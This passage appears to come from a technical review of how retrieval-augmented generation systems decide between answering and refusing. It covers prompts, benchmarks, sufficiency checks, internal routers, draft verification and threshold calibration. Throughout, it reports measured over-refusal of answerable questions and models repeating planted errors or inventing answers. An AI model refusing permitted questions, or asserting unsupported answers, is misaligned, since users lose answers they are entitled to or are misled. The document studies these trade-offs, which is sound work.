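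| Refusal | "If they don't, reply 'I found nothing in these passages about' and name the missing fact." | Guessing because the prompt offers no other way to finish |
| Partial answer | "If they answer only part of the question, answer that part and name the rest." | Refusing a whole question because of one gap |
| Denials | "Don't say that something doesn't exist unless a passage says so." | Turning a failed search into a false claim |

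The first line applies the context-only rule. An operator who also lets the model use its memory has to name both sources, and the wording is easy to get wrong. In their Minecraft test, Thakur and colleagues told models to refuse "if the provided context or your own knowledge does not contain the answer". Taken literally, that tells the model to refuse whenever *either* source lacks the answer, even if the other has it. A safer wording is "if neither the passages nor your own knowledge contains the answer".

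The quotations come before the answer because each token a model writes depends on the text before it, so a quotation can shape the answer only if the model copies it first. Software can also search the passages for each quotation and reject the reply if the quoted text isn't there. But a model can quote the rule on employees' leave accurately and still apply it to a contractor, so the next line is an instruction to compare the quotations with the question.

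That line also has to discourage needless refusals, since an answer may be spread over several passages. Chen and colleagues address both needless refusals and guessing in a prompt for judging evidence: "Combining facts across documents is allowed; guessing beyond the documents is not."

A fixed refusal phrase is easy for software to detect, but it doesn't guarantee that the refusal is right. Thakur and colleagues asked models to reply "The provided context does not contain the answer", followed by what the model would need to know. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave this reply when asked which mob would make a cave spider run away, although the top passage said that cave spiders are scared of armadillos. Other models gave the phrase and then said that the item in the question didn't exist. Nine replies in a hand-labelled sample of 70 did this, and a program searching for the phrase would have counted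 all nine as proper refusals. The last line of the prompt is meant to prevent such replies, but its effect is uncertain because Thakur and colleagues did not test whether warning models about newer items would reduce the denials.

### The same questions with missing and misleading evidence

GRAB-RAG, Setiawan's benchmark from August 2026, measures what a refusal instruction achieves. It has 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, and puts each one to a model with different sets of five passages:

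- In the supportive condition, all five slots hold passages that the dataset marks as containing the evidence. Each question has only one or two of these, so they repeat.
- In the degraded condition, three slots hold those passages and two hold related passages without the answer.
- In the missing condition, all five passages are related to the question but lack the answer.
- In the misleading condition, one passage has been edited to support a wrong answer, and the other four lack any answer.

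For the question of who the president of India is, the original passage has Ram Nath Kovind taking office in July 2017, and the edited one replaces his name with Jaime Jarrín. The editing program could make a suitable change for only 532 of the 1,000 questions, so the comparisons between missing and misleading evidence use those. Some changes were clumsy, such as one that produced a conflict between the Republic of Indonesia and Samuel Adams Brewery. Setiawan checked 200 edits by hand and judged 13% broken, but leaving those out did not change the pattern of results.

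Setiawan compared five policies on Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all small enough to run on a home computer. The first policy was an instruction to use only the context, and the second added permission to abstain if the context lacked enough information. The third was an instruction to reason about whether the context was sufficient before deciding whether to answer. The last two kept the second policy's prompt and added a check on the answer.

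The table averages results over the three models and two datasets. In the last two columns, a refusal counts as false only if the model answered the question correctly under the second policy when given supportive passages. The second policy therefore scores zero in the first of these two columns.

| Policy | Answered, evidence missing | Answered, evidence misleading | Answered, evidence supportive | False refusals, supportive | False refusals, degraded |
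|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Permission to abstain | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Reasoning first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Conflict check | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Entailment check | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

When models were allowed to abstain, none answered more than 1% of the questions in either dataset if the evidence was missing. With one misleading passage, the share of questions answered ranged from 13.6% to 74.3%. Of the answers they gave to misleading contexts, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct.

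Even with good passages, allowing the three models to abstain turned a total of 378 answers into refusals. Of those answers, 173 exactly matched the expected one. Another 134 shared at least one word with it, so some of those 134 were probably right too. The remaining 71 shared no words with the expected answer.

#### What the misleading condition measures

Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading context as a failure. But the edited passage about India's president, though false, is sufficient context, so a model that names Jarrín has followed its instructions. The 41.6% is therefore better read as a limit of the instruction than as a failure to follow it.

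The average also hides a large difference between the datasets. With permission to abstain, the models answered about 63% of the misleading cases from Natural Questions but only 20% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that an edit to a multi-hop question often breaks the chain of facts, which makes the error easier to notice. But many of the HotpotQA refusals may simply be responses to insufficient evidence. These questions need two passages, and the misleading set contains one edited passage and four that lack the answer, so the second needed passage is apparently missing. The Natural Questions figure is therefore probably the better guide to how models respond when a document contains a convincing mistake.

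#### Reasoning before the decision

Asking for reasoning first lowered the answer rate on misleading contexts by less than four points, and all of the reduction came from Phi-4-mini. Phi-4-mini's rate on Natural Questions fell from 43.1% to 25.7%, but it also refused 16.2% of the supportive cases it had previously answered correctly. Llama's rate didn't change on Natural Questions and rose by three points on HotpotQA.

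This may not have been a fair test of reasoning. To prevent badly formatted replies, Setiawan forced every reply into a template with four fields in a fixed order: decision, answer, confidence and reasoning. If the third policy used the template as published, the model had to write "answer" or "abstain" before any reasoning. An operator who wants reasoning or quotations to affect the decision should put those fields first.

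Thakur and colleagues offer a better test, because 13 of their models have a thinking mode that reasons before replying. With passages from one search, turning it on lowered the share of unanswerable questions on which a model replied that it lacked the answer by an average of 0.9 percentage points. The six Qwen3 models improved by 11.6 points on average, while the other seven got worse by the same amount. Thinking raised accuracy on the answerable questions by 3.4 points, but whether it helps with refusal has to be tested on the model in use.

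#### Checking the answer against memory

In the conflict check, the system prompts the model with the same question twice, once with the passages and once without. If the model abstains with the passages, the system refuses. If the model has no confident answer from memory, the system keeps the answer from the passages. If the model has both answers, the system keeps the one from the passages when the wording of the two answers largely agrees, and otherwise refuses.

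This check cut the answer rate on misleading contexts to 13.3%, but it also discarded half of the correct answers on supportive ones. Without passages, the models correctly answered only 12% of the questions that had misleading versions, yet their stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when they did answer from memory. A handbook system with this check could correctly find four weeks in the handbook, produce a typical figure of two weeks from memory, and refuse because the two disagree. People use RAG largely to get answers that the model can't supply from memory, and this check tends to block those answers.

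If 5% of contexts are misleading and the rest are supportive, the conflict check would stop about 14 answers based on misleading contexts and about 436 based on supportive ones per 1,000 questions. Loosening the test of agreement barely helps, since even at a much lower threshold the check refused 40.4% of the questions it should have let through.

The entailment check uses a separate model to judge whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory, instead of comparing wording. It produced fewer false refusals on supportive contexts (31.0%) and was almost as effective on misleading ones. It fails when the answer from memory contains the same error as the edited passage, because the two don't contradict each other.

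To see how many false refusals came from misremembered answers, Setiawan gave the entailment model the correct answer instead of the remembered one. For Llama on Natural Questions, false refusals on supportive contexts fell from 30.5% to 1.1%. On degraded contexts they fell only from 63.9% to 58.3%, perhaps because the entailment model misclassified related passages as contradictory. A live system doesn't have the correct answer, and Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools, not as methods to deploy.

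### Why twelve other models rarely refused

The near-perfect refusals on missing evidence are hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' test of twelve open models, which also included an instruction to refuse. On average, the models answered 63.6% of the cases with insufficient evidence and refused 13.9% of those with sufficient evidence.

| Model | Answered, insufficient context | Refused, sufficient context |
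|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.3% | 13.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.0% | 7.7% |
| Falcon3-7B | 68.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.7% | 12.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |

Model size doesn't explain the difference. The four models here with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered between 61.3% and 82.7% of the insufficient cases, while Setiawan's two models of that size answered fewer than 1%.

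The passages differed in how close they came to being sufficient. Setiawan removed every passage marked as evidence and replaced them with the best remaining passages. Chen and colleagues mostly used contexts that were nearly sufficient. Their HotpotQA cases lack only one needed passage, and their SQuAD 2.0 questions were written to look answerable, so a model has much more material from which to construct a wrong answer.

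The reply format probably mattered too. Every prompt in GRAB-RAG, including the one meant to contain no hint about abstaining, ended with a template whose first field had to be "answer" or "abstain", so the model had to choose between the two before writing anything else. That may be why the models refused nearly all the missing-evidence cases even without permission to abstain, apart from Phi-4-mini on Natural Questions. Chen and colleagues let the model write a short reply of up to 24 tokens, so a refusal was only one of many plausible ways to begin.

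How much each factor contributed is unknown, because the two studies also used different models and neither varied the format and the passages separately. An operator can easily test the format by running the same questions with and without a compulsory decision field. The results from Chen and colleagues are the more relevant warning for the handbook, because the contractor's question is the same kind of near miss. Even with a one-line instruction to refuse, most of the models they tested answered such questions more than half the time.

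However, their false refusal rates may be somewhat too high because they cut each passage to 1,600 characters, which could have removed the key sentence from a long passage. A model would then have been right to refuse, but the test would have counted the refusal as wrong.

### The price of a strict prompt

An operator may try a stricter instruction if a mild one leaves too many invented answers. Thakur and colleagues tested the context-only prompt from RefusalBench on 243 unanswerable and 299 answerable questions about Minecraft. They used nine configurations of six open models and provided only the top-ranked retrieved passage for each question.

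With the strict prompt, the models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. With Thakur and colleagues' own prompt, which lets models use knowledge from their training, the models declined only 5–19% of the answerable questions.

Much of that difference comes from the search and the choice of rule. The search retrieved the passage used to write the question for only 46% of the answerable questions. For most of the others, a model that followed the context-only rule would have been right to refuse, even if it knew the answer. But missing passages don't fully explain the results of the most cautious configuration, which declined 78% of the answerable questions. Even if it refused all of the 54% without the source passage, it must also have refused about half of the questions that came with it. A strict prompt can therefore make a model refuse even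 when it has the source passage.

The permissive prompt also has a drawback. In the main experiment, which supplied five passages with each question, models given this prompt replied that they lacked the answer to only 56.4% of the unanswerable questions on average. Most of their other replies were guesses, and some denied the question's premise.

Changing only the prompt can greatly change how often a model refuses. With Thakur and colleagues' prompt, Qwen2.5 3B, which has no special training in refusal, responded that the needed knowledge was missing on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions. With a template written for Abstain-R1, the model trained to refuse and explain, that share rose to 75.7%. But Qwen then attempted only 75.9% of the answerable questions, a smaller share than in any of the 40 configurations in the main experiment.

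### Adding a hard gate to the instruction

An instruction to refuse works only if the model follows it. A hard gate is software that can block an answer even when the model does not refuse. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested an instruction and a gate, separately and together, on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which are all now old models.

The gate uses three measurements, each between 0 and 1. *A* is the level of agreement among three replies to the same question, *P* is the overlap between replies to the original question and a rephrased one, and *C* is the share of the reply's main words that appear in the context. The gate calculates a support deficit,

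S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3,

and blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. In other words, an answer passes if the three measurements average at least 0.45.

The main test had 50 questions, ten of each of five types: answerable, unanswerable, conflicting sources, related passages without the answer, and unanswerable questions with pressure to answer confidently. The table shows the share of questions that were correctly answered or correctly refused.

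| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 94% | 76% | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 98% | 80% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 98% | 82% | 98% |

Hintsanen concludes that neither method is sufficient alone, but the figures give little support for adding the gate. The gate did not change the totals for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and the two-point gain for GPT-3.5-turbo comes from one question. The over-refusal rate is just as uncertain. With the instruction, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each refused one of the ten answerable questions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

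The gate let through answers to seven of the ten cases with conflicting sources, because GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o tended to pick one source and repeat it, so their replies were consistent and used words from the context. It would probably also let through an answer to the contractor's question, since a model that answers "four weeks" every time is repeating a figure from the handbook. In the ten cases with related but insufficient passages, GPT-4o-mini answered three without either method, two with the gate and none with the instruction.

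The gate helped in a second test, of 100 questions with no context. With the instruction alone, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 of them, and adding the gate raised this to 100. But *C* is always zero when there is no context, so an answer could pass only if *A* and *P* averaged at least 0.675, and the gate was bound to block most replies. GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions with the instruction alone and on 98 with both methods. The gate can't turn an abstention into an answer, so the two-point drop must come from random variation between runs. That drop is as large as the gate's gain in the main test. Hintsanen estimates that using both methods takes about 22 model calls per question.

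## Adding a separate check on the evidence

An instruction to refuse still relies on the generator, which tends to guess, to decide when the evidence is insufficient. A separate check handles part of that decision. It can run before the generator writes anything, while the generator processes the prompt, or after it drafts an answer.

| Where the check runs | What it reads | Added cost | Works with closed models |
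|---|---|---|---|
| Before generation | Question and passages | One more model call, or about 37 ms with a small local checker | Yes |
| Inside the generator | Numbers the generator computes as it reads the prompt | Almost nothing once trained | No |
| After a draft | Question, passages and draft | The check comes on top of a full draft | Yes |

An operator can use a closed model only through its owner's service, and so can't see the model's internal numbers. Checking a draft is the slowest option, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems that act as agents, estimates that it doubles the time to produce an answer. A check before generation can also save money, because the operator doesn't pay to generate an answer when the system refuses at that point.

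### Rating the context before answering

Joren and colleagues check the evidence by prompting a language model to judge whether the context is sufficient, without showing it the correct answer. They instruct the model to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, answer them one at a time, and then output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient.

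Joren and colleagues compared several raters on their 115 hand-labelled cases, many of which contain closely related text that doesn't answer the question.

| Rater | Accuracy | Share of sufficient contexts accepted | Share of accepted contexts that were sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| FLAMe, a smaller Google model trained to rate text | 87.8% | 93.5% | 85.3% |
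| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | 87.0% | 87.1% | 88.5% |
| Entailment model, given the correct answer | 82.6% | 72.6% | 93.8% |
| Text search for the correct answer | 80.9% | 75.8% | 87.0% |

One worked example raised Gemini's accuracy by six points to 93%, though with only 115 cases, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. FLAMe accepted as many of the sufficient contexts as Gemini did. But the rates imply that it made more of the errors that lead to invented answers, accepting about 10 of the 53 insufficient contexts, compared with four for Gemini.

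FLAMe can process only short texts, so the researchers split each context into 1,600-token pieces and labeled the whole context sufficient if any piece was. This method can miss an answer that depends on facts in two different pieces. The FLAMe prompt printed in the paper swaps the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient", so an operator who copies it should correct it first.

### Why refusing on the label alone loses good answers

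The simplest way to use a rater is to have the system refuse whenever the rater outputs 0. Joren and colleagues advise against this because the leading models they tested still correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context.

The researchers sorted these correct answers by type. Some were correct by chance, on yes-or-no questions or questions with few possible answers. In others, the context supplied part of a chain of facts and the model filled in the rest. For example, one context lists the actresses in a film, and the question is which role one of them played in a television series. Sometimes the model happened to interpret an ambiguous question as intended, and sometimes the rater's label was wrong. The researchers believe most of the correct answers came from what the models had learned in training.

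Refusing whenever the context is insufficient can discard many correct answers. The rater judged the context insufficient for 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions, and GPT-4o answered 61.4% of those correctly. Refusing them all would discard correct answers to about 34% of the questions in the dataset and prevent wrong answers to at most 21%.

This is a real loss only if the operator lets the model answer from memory, since the context-only rule requires a refusal in these cases anyway. The loss is also smaller when the model can't recall the answers. The researchers chose the 115 hand-labelled cases to depend heavily on context, and five models were right on only 8–23% of those with insufficient context. The share would probably be lower still for questions about a private handbook, so refusing on the label alone makes more sense there than for questions about public facts.

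### Combining the label with confidence

For systems that may answer from memory, Joren and colleagues propose selective generation, which combines the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer:

1. The generator answers the question and estimates the probability that its answer is correct. For closed models, one prompt asks for the two most likely answers and their probabilities. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct.
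2. FLAMe labels the context sufficient (1) or insufficient (0).
3. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to past examples, combines the two numbers into one score.
4. The system answers if the score reaches a threshold, which sets the coverage, and refuses otherwise.

Written as the estimated probability *p* that the answer is right, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·c + d·s)),

where *c* is the confidence, *s* is the label, and *a*, *b* and *d* are weights learned from questions with known answers. Suppose the weights are a = −3, b = 5 and d = 1.5, and the threshold is 0.8. An answer with a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.92 if the context is sufficient and 0.73 if it isn't, so the system gives it only in the first case. An answer with a confidence of 0.98 scores 0.87 even without sufficient context, so a fact the model knows well can still get through.

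The researchers compared this method with a threshold on confidence alone. At the same coverage, adding the label raised the share of the model's answers that were correct by 2–10% in the cases where it helped. The largest gain, over 10%, was for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA when it answered few questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% on the same dataset when it answered about 70% of the questions.

Gemma gained nothing from the label on MuSiQue, where it was right only 18.4% of the time and the fitted formula gave the label a weight of zero. Joren and colleagues suggest that when most answers are wrong, confidence alone predicts most of the errors. The method therefore needs a generator that uses sufficient context reasonably well. It also needs an informative confidence score, which the small models in Setiawan's test did not produce.

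### RINSE, a check small enough to run on every question

RINSE, which Chen and colleagues introduced in September 2026, judges sufficiency without a large model. It combines three small models, called readers, and the largest has 1.5 billion parameters. Each looks for a different sign that the evidence falls short:

- The content reader cuts the question into overlapping fragments of about four words and finds the best match for each fragment in any one passage. A fragment with no good match suggests that the passages leave out part of the question.
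- The span reader looks for a phrase in each passage that could be the answer, and compares its score with the score for "no answer here". It keeps the result from the most promising passage.
- The latent reader is a small language model that reads the question and the five most relevant passages together. RINSE doesn't ask it for a verdict. It measures how closely the model's internal numbers resemble those it produced for sufficient contexts in training.

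The readers could easily give different results for the contractor's question. The fragment "paid leave do contractors" has no good match, because one passage covers leave and another covers contractors, but the span reader would probably accept "four weeks" as a possible answer.

RINSE adds up the readers' scores after putting them on a common scale:

s(q, E) = Σ [h_r(q, E) − c_r(|E|) − μ_r] / σ_r

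Here *q* is the question, *E* is the set of passages and *h_r* is the raw score from reader *r*. Larger sets tend to score higher because they offer more chances of a match, so *c_r* subtracts the score expected from the number of passages alone. The mean μ_r and standard deviation σ_r come from the training data. If a reader's raw score is 7, its expected score is 5, μ_r is 0 and σ_r is 2, that reader adds 1 to the total. All three readers count equally.

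Chen and colleagues tested RINSE on the six datasets they had audited for shortcuts. As in the audit, they measured pairwise accuracy, which is how often the sufficient case in a pair scores higher. The frontier model was GPT-6 Luna with Joren and colleagues' prompt, and the best earlier method was Self-RAG.

| Dataset | RINSE | GPT-6 Luna | Self-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.684 | 0.799 | 0.752 |
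| IIRC | 0.926 | 0.813 | 0.688 |
| NeoQA | 0.773 | 0.676 | 0.644 |
| HotpotQA | 0.853 | 0.764 | 0.696 |
| MuSiQue | 0.813 | 0.788 | 0.759 |
| Fresh Wikipedia | 0.973 | 0.864 | 0.939 |
| Average | 0.837 | 0.784 | 0.746 |

RINSE has the highest average, but the comparison puts GPT-6 Luna at a disadvantage. GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no labels, so it tied on 26–57% of the pairs and got half credit for each tie, whereas RINSE's finer scale almost never produces ties. GPT-6 Luna might have done better with graded scores.

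RINSE's lead on IIRC should also be interpreted cautiously, because many of that dataset's labels can be inferred from the number of passages. On the IIRC pairs with equal numbers of passages, RINSE scored 0.773 and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.774. RINSE did worst on SQuAD 2.0, the dataset whose unanswerable questions most resemble the contractor's, and GPT-6 Luna was well ahead on it.

Chen and colleagues also compared the results of two real search methods, using questions for which only one method had found all the needed passages. RINSE scored 0.813 and GPT-6 Luna 0.800, so a small local check can score close to a frontier model on real search results.

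RINSE's clearest advantage is its speed. RINSE took a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one data-centre GPU, less than any of the twelve generators took to write a short answer. Large sets of passages take longer, and the slowest 5% of questions took over 600 milliseconds. Because RINSE reads only the question and the passages, it can run before any generator, including a closed one.

#### From a ranking to a decision

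Pairwise accuracy measures how well a check ranks the cases within each pair, but it doesn't supply a threshold. Suppose the sufficient case scores 2 and the insufficient case scores 1 in one pair, while in another they score 0.5 and −0.5. The check ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold accepts both sufficient cases and rejects both insufficient ones.

Chen and colleagues set a threshold for RINSE on training data and used it as a gate in front of their twelve generators. On average, the gate reduced the share of cases the generators answered from 63.6% to 51.1% when the retrieved text was insufficient, and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. It also cut generation time by 13.3%.

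That is a modest result for a check with an average pairwise accuracy of 0.837. If 5% of users' questions were unanswerable, the same changes would prevent about six unsupported answers per 1,000 questions and block about 74 answers to questions that the passages answer. An operator whose users mostly ask answerable questions would need a looser threshold.

### Reading the decision inside the generator

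A language model processes the prompt in layers before it starts writing. Each layer produces lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states, that represent the model's intermediate results. These numbers can contain signs that the evidence is insufficient even when the model answers anyway.

*Knowing Before Answering* trains a logistic regression router to detect those signs. The router takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, usually from a middle layer, and chooses between answering, refusing and reporting a conflict. The paper tests it on 16 open models with three versions of each question: one with the answer in the passages, one without it, and one with two passages that contradict each other. The table gives results for five of the models. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

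| Model | Best prompt, accuracy | Router, accuracy | Router chose to answer when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 91% | 8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 67% | 90% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 80% | 89% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 82% | 7% |
| Falcon-H1-Tiny-90M | 35% | 69% | 13% |

The router's advantage over prompting comes partly from the choice of models. Several, including Qwen3.5-27B, are base models without instruction training, so a prompt telling them to refuse had little chance of working. On gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, the best prompt matched the router's accuracy. The router also over-refuses, failing to choose "answer" for 14% of the answerable cases with OLMo-3.1-32B and 31% with gpt-oss-20b.

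The router can refuse more selectively if the operator uses only its most confident decisions. Across twelve models, its average accuracy was 88.8% on the most confident 80% of decisions and 94.3% on the most confident half. The system would still need a way to handle the remaining questions, such as passing them to a person.

Changes to the prompt can make the router less accurate. Its accuracy dropped when the question came before the passages. With Llama-3.2-3B, a router trained only on prompts with five passages was 83.8% accurate with five passages but 67.5% accurate with 20. On RAGTruth, a set of more natural RAG examples, routers for four models were 84–92% accurate without further training. But their F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, were only 0.63–0.65, which suggests that they did poorly on the rarer class. An operator would also have to train a new router after switching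 generators.

#### Why models answer anyway

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models answer when their activations contain signs that they should refuse. It covers ten open models, tested on SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and a set of questions with no definite answer.

Just before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. The researchers compared the tokens that could begin an answer with those that could begin a refusal such as "I don't know":

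Δ = highest score for a token that begins an answer − highest score for a token that begins a refusal

If Δ is zero or more, the model is leaning towards an answer. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Δ was generally lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models distinguished between the two to some extent. But it was still zero or more for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

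The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that determine Δ. They gave every part an adjustable gate and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, leaving the model itself unchanged. They repeated the training while pushing all the gates open, then while pushing them all closed, and counted a part as important if its gate resisted the push. Only about 5% of the parts in a typical model met this criterion.

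The parts of the model that favour answering tend to come before those that favour refusing. By the time the refusal signals arrive, the model is already strongly inclined to answer, and the signals are often too weak to reverse this. Amplifying the answering parts tenfold almost eliminated false refusals, but even amplifying the refusing parts a thousandfold did not eliminate unsupported answers.

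Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small neural network to decide from the signals in these parts before the model combines them. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, and the false refusal rate fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The averages imply that the missed refusal rate fell much less, from 29.6% to about 24.5%, so the network was better at preventing needless refusals than invented answers.

### Checking a draft answer

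A check that runs after the generator can examine the specific claims in the draft. It usually uses an entailment model, and the statement it checks has to combine the answer with the question. If the question is how much paid leave contractors get, "four weeks" would pass on its own because it appears in the handbook, but "contractors get four weeks of paid leave" should fail.

Checking passages one at a time works badly for questions that need several facts. If the system keeps only the best score, it can overlook missing evidence because one passage is supportive. If it averages the scores, several irrelevant passages can outweigh one that contradicts the answer. *SURE-RAG* combines the scores for all the passages with measures of how much the passages disagree and how many claims they cover, then classifies the answer as supported, refuted or insufficiently supported.

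On test cases built from HotpotQA, *SURE-RAG* had an average F1 score of 0.908 over the three classes, compared with 0.652 for simple averaging and 0.728 for GPT-4o as a judge. A model that read all the passages at once scored 0.889, so reading the evidence as a whole seems to matter more than the particular formula. When the system gave only the 30% of answers it rated safest, 16.4% of them still lacked support.

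The result didn't carry over to HaluBench, a collection of more natural hallucinations. *SURE-RAG* had an F1 score of 0.334 at detecting unsafe answers there, compared with 0.739 for GPT-4o. A check trained on constructed gaps may therefore not detect the mistakes that an operator's own generator makes.

#### Which model should do the checking

The generator is a poor checker of its own work. *VeriCite* (2025) compared three checkers on 200 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered. Both the answers and their citations were worse when Llama checked them than when a small entailment model did. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, made the answers only slightly more accurate than the entailment model did and used far more compute.

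An operator can also use a small model for the easy claims and a large one for the rest. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), an entailment model settled a claim if its confidence was above 99% and otherwise passed it to a language model. The entailment model settled 261 of 659 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, which cut the use of the language model by about 40%. Together, the two models were 94.0% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the language model alone.

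If the large model returns only a verdict, the system can't tell the user what is missing. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) prompts for four scores between 0 and 1: how well the passages support the draft, how strongly they contradict it or one another, what share of the required facts is missing, and how uncertain a careful reader would still be. A system could report both sources when the contradiction score is high, and refuse or search again when too many facts are missing.

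#### False alarms and citations that prove nothing

Many systems reject an answer if any one of its claims fails a check, so longer answers are more likely to be rejected by mistake. *PremiseCheck* (2026) reports false alarms in fact-checking peer reviews. MiniCheck-7B, a fact-checking model, gave 25.5% of premises a low score, mostly in error, compared with 11.2% for another verifier. At those rates, and if the errors were independent, a correct answer with three claims would fail about 59% of the time with MiniCheck and 30% of the time with the other model. A system that removed only the failed claims would lose less of the correct answer.

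Some systems check citations instead of meaning. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a tax assistant that must cite a document and page in every paragraph. If a citation is missing or badly formatted, the system regenerates the answer, and it refuses after repeated failures. It also refuses before generation if the best search result scores too low.

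All the accepted answers had correctly formatted citations, but the cited text fully supported the claim in only 94.5% of cases. The exact figure is uncertain because the study used just 55 questions. A format check can confirm that a cited page exists, but not that it supports the claim. "Contractors get four weeks of paid leave (handbook, page 12)" would pass even if page 12 describes leave for employees, not contractors. *SoK* warns that a model may attach irrelevant evidence to a claim just to satisfy a citation requirement.

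### Choosing a threshold on held-out questions

Whichever check an operator uses, someone has to choose the minimum score at which the system answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the task as answering as many questions as possible while keeping risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, within a limit. Choosing the minimum score requires held-out data, meaning labelled questions that were not used to train the check.

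Suppose the handbook's operator has 800 such questions, drawn at random from those that users ask. The operator sets 400 aside and runs the others through the system, recording each answer and its score from the check. Of the 400 questions run, 360 have answers in the handbook and 40 do not. The invented results below cover five thresholds, with any answer to an unanswerable question counted as wrong. In the last column, a wrong answer is treated as four times as harmful as a right one is useful (λ = 4).

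| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | False refusal rate | Right − 4 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 310 | 90 | 100% | 22.5% | 0% | −50 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 50 | 87.5% | 14.3% | 8.3% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 284 | 26 | 77.5% | 8.4% | 16.7% | 180 |
| 0.7 | 252 | 13 | 66.3% | 4.9% | 27.8% | 200 |
| 0.9 | 156 | 4 | 40.0% | 2.5% | 55.8% | 140 |

The best of the five thresholds is 0.7. Moving from 0.5 to 0.7 removes 13 wrong answers and 32 right ones, which is worthwhile only if λ is above about 2.5. An operator with λ at 1 should choose 0.5. If the check's score were an accurate probability that the answer is right, the earlier formula would give a threshold of 0.8 without this work, but most checks don't produce such scores.

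The 4.9% risk at the 0.7 threshold is probably too low. It is based on only 13 wrong answers among 265, which is compatible with a true risk of almost 8%. The operator also picked this threshold because it did well on these same questions. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk of a threshold chosen this way as a separate statistical question from the quality of the confidence scores.

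The operator therefore fixes the threshold at 0.7 and runs the system once on the other 400 questions. Suppose it answers 270 of them and gets 16 wrong, a risk of 5.9%. The operator can then be 95% confident that the true risk is below about 9%, which would satisfy a limit of 10% but not one of 5%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 might not be enough to show that the risk is below 5% either, since even four wrong answers among 160 are compatible with a true risk of nearly 6%. The operator would need more labelled questions.

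*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) automates the choice of threshold. Given a target risk and a set of labelled prompts, its algorithm returns a threshold that should keep the risk on new prompts close to the target with a chosen level of confidence. In its tests, the actual risk came close to the target, with some variation because the samples were small. Such guarantees hold only while new questions resemble the labelled ones. If the company starts hiring many more contractors, or replaces the generator or the search tool, the operator should label a new sample and choose the threshold again.

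## Searching again before refusing

When a check rejects the context, the system can search again before refusing, because the answer may be in the collection under different words. Suppose the handbook did cover contractors' leave but called contractors "external staff". The first search might miss that page, but a second search for "external staff leave" would probably find it.

A system that searches repeatedly follows a loop:

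1. Search with the user's question.
2. Judge whether the passages are sufficient and, if they aren't, name the missing fact.
3. Write a new query for that fact and search again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the passages are sufficient or more searching looks pointless, then answer or refuse.

The loop grew out of two earlier methods. Self-RAG (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to write special tokens that can trigger a search or a critique. Corrective RAG (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to score the relevance of the retrieved passages. Researchers use the term "search agent" for a model that runs the loop itself.

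Searching again should reduce over-refusal, but it is risky when the collection doesn't contain the answer. Semantic search always returns something, so each round then adds more passages to the context that are related to the question but don't answer it.

### Repeated searches when there is no answer

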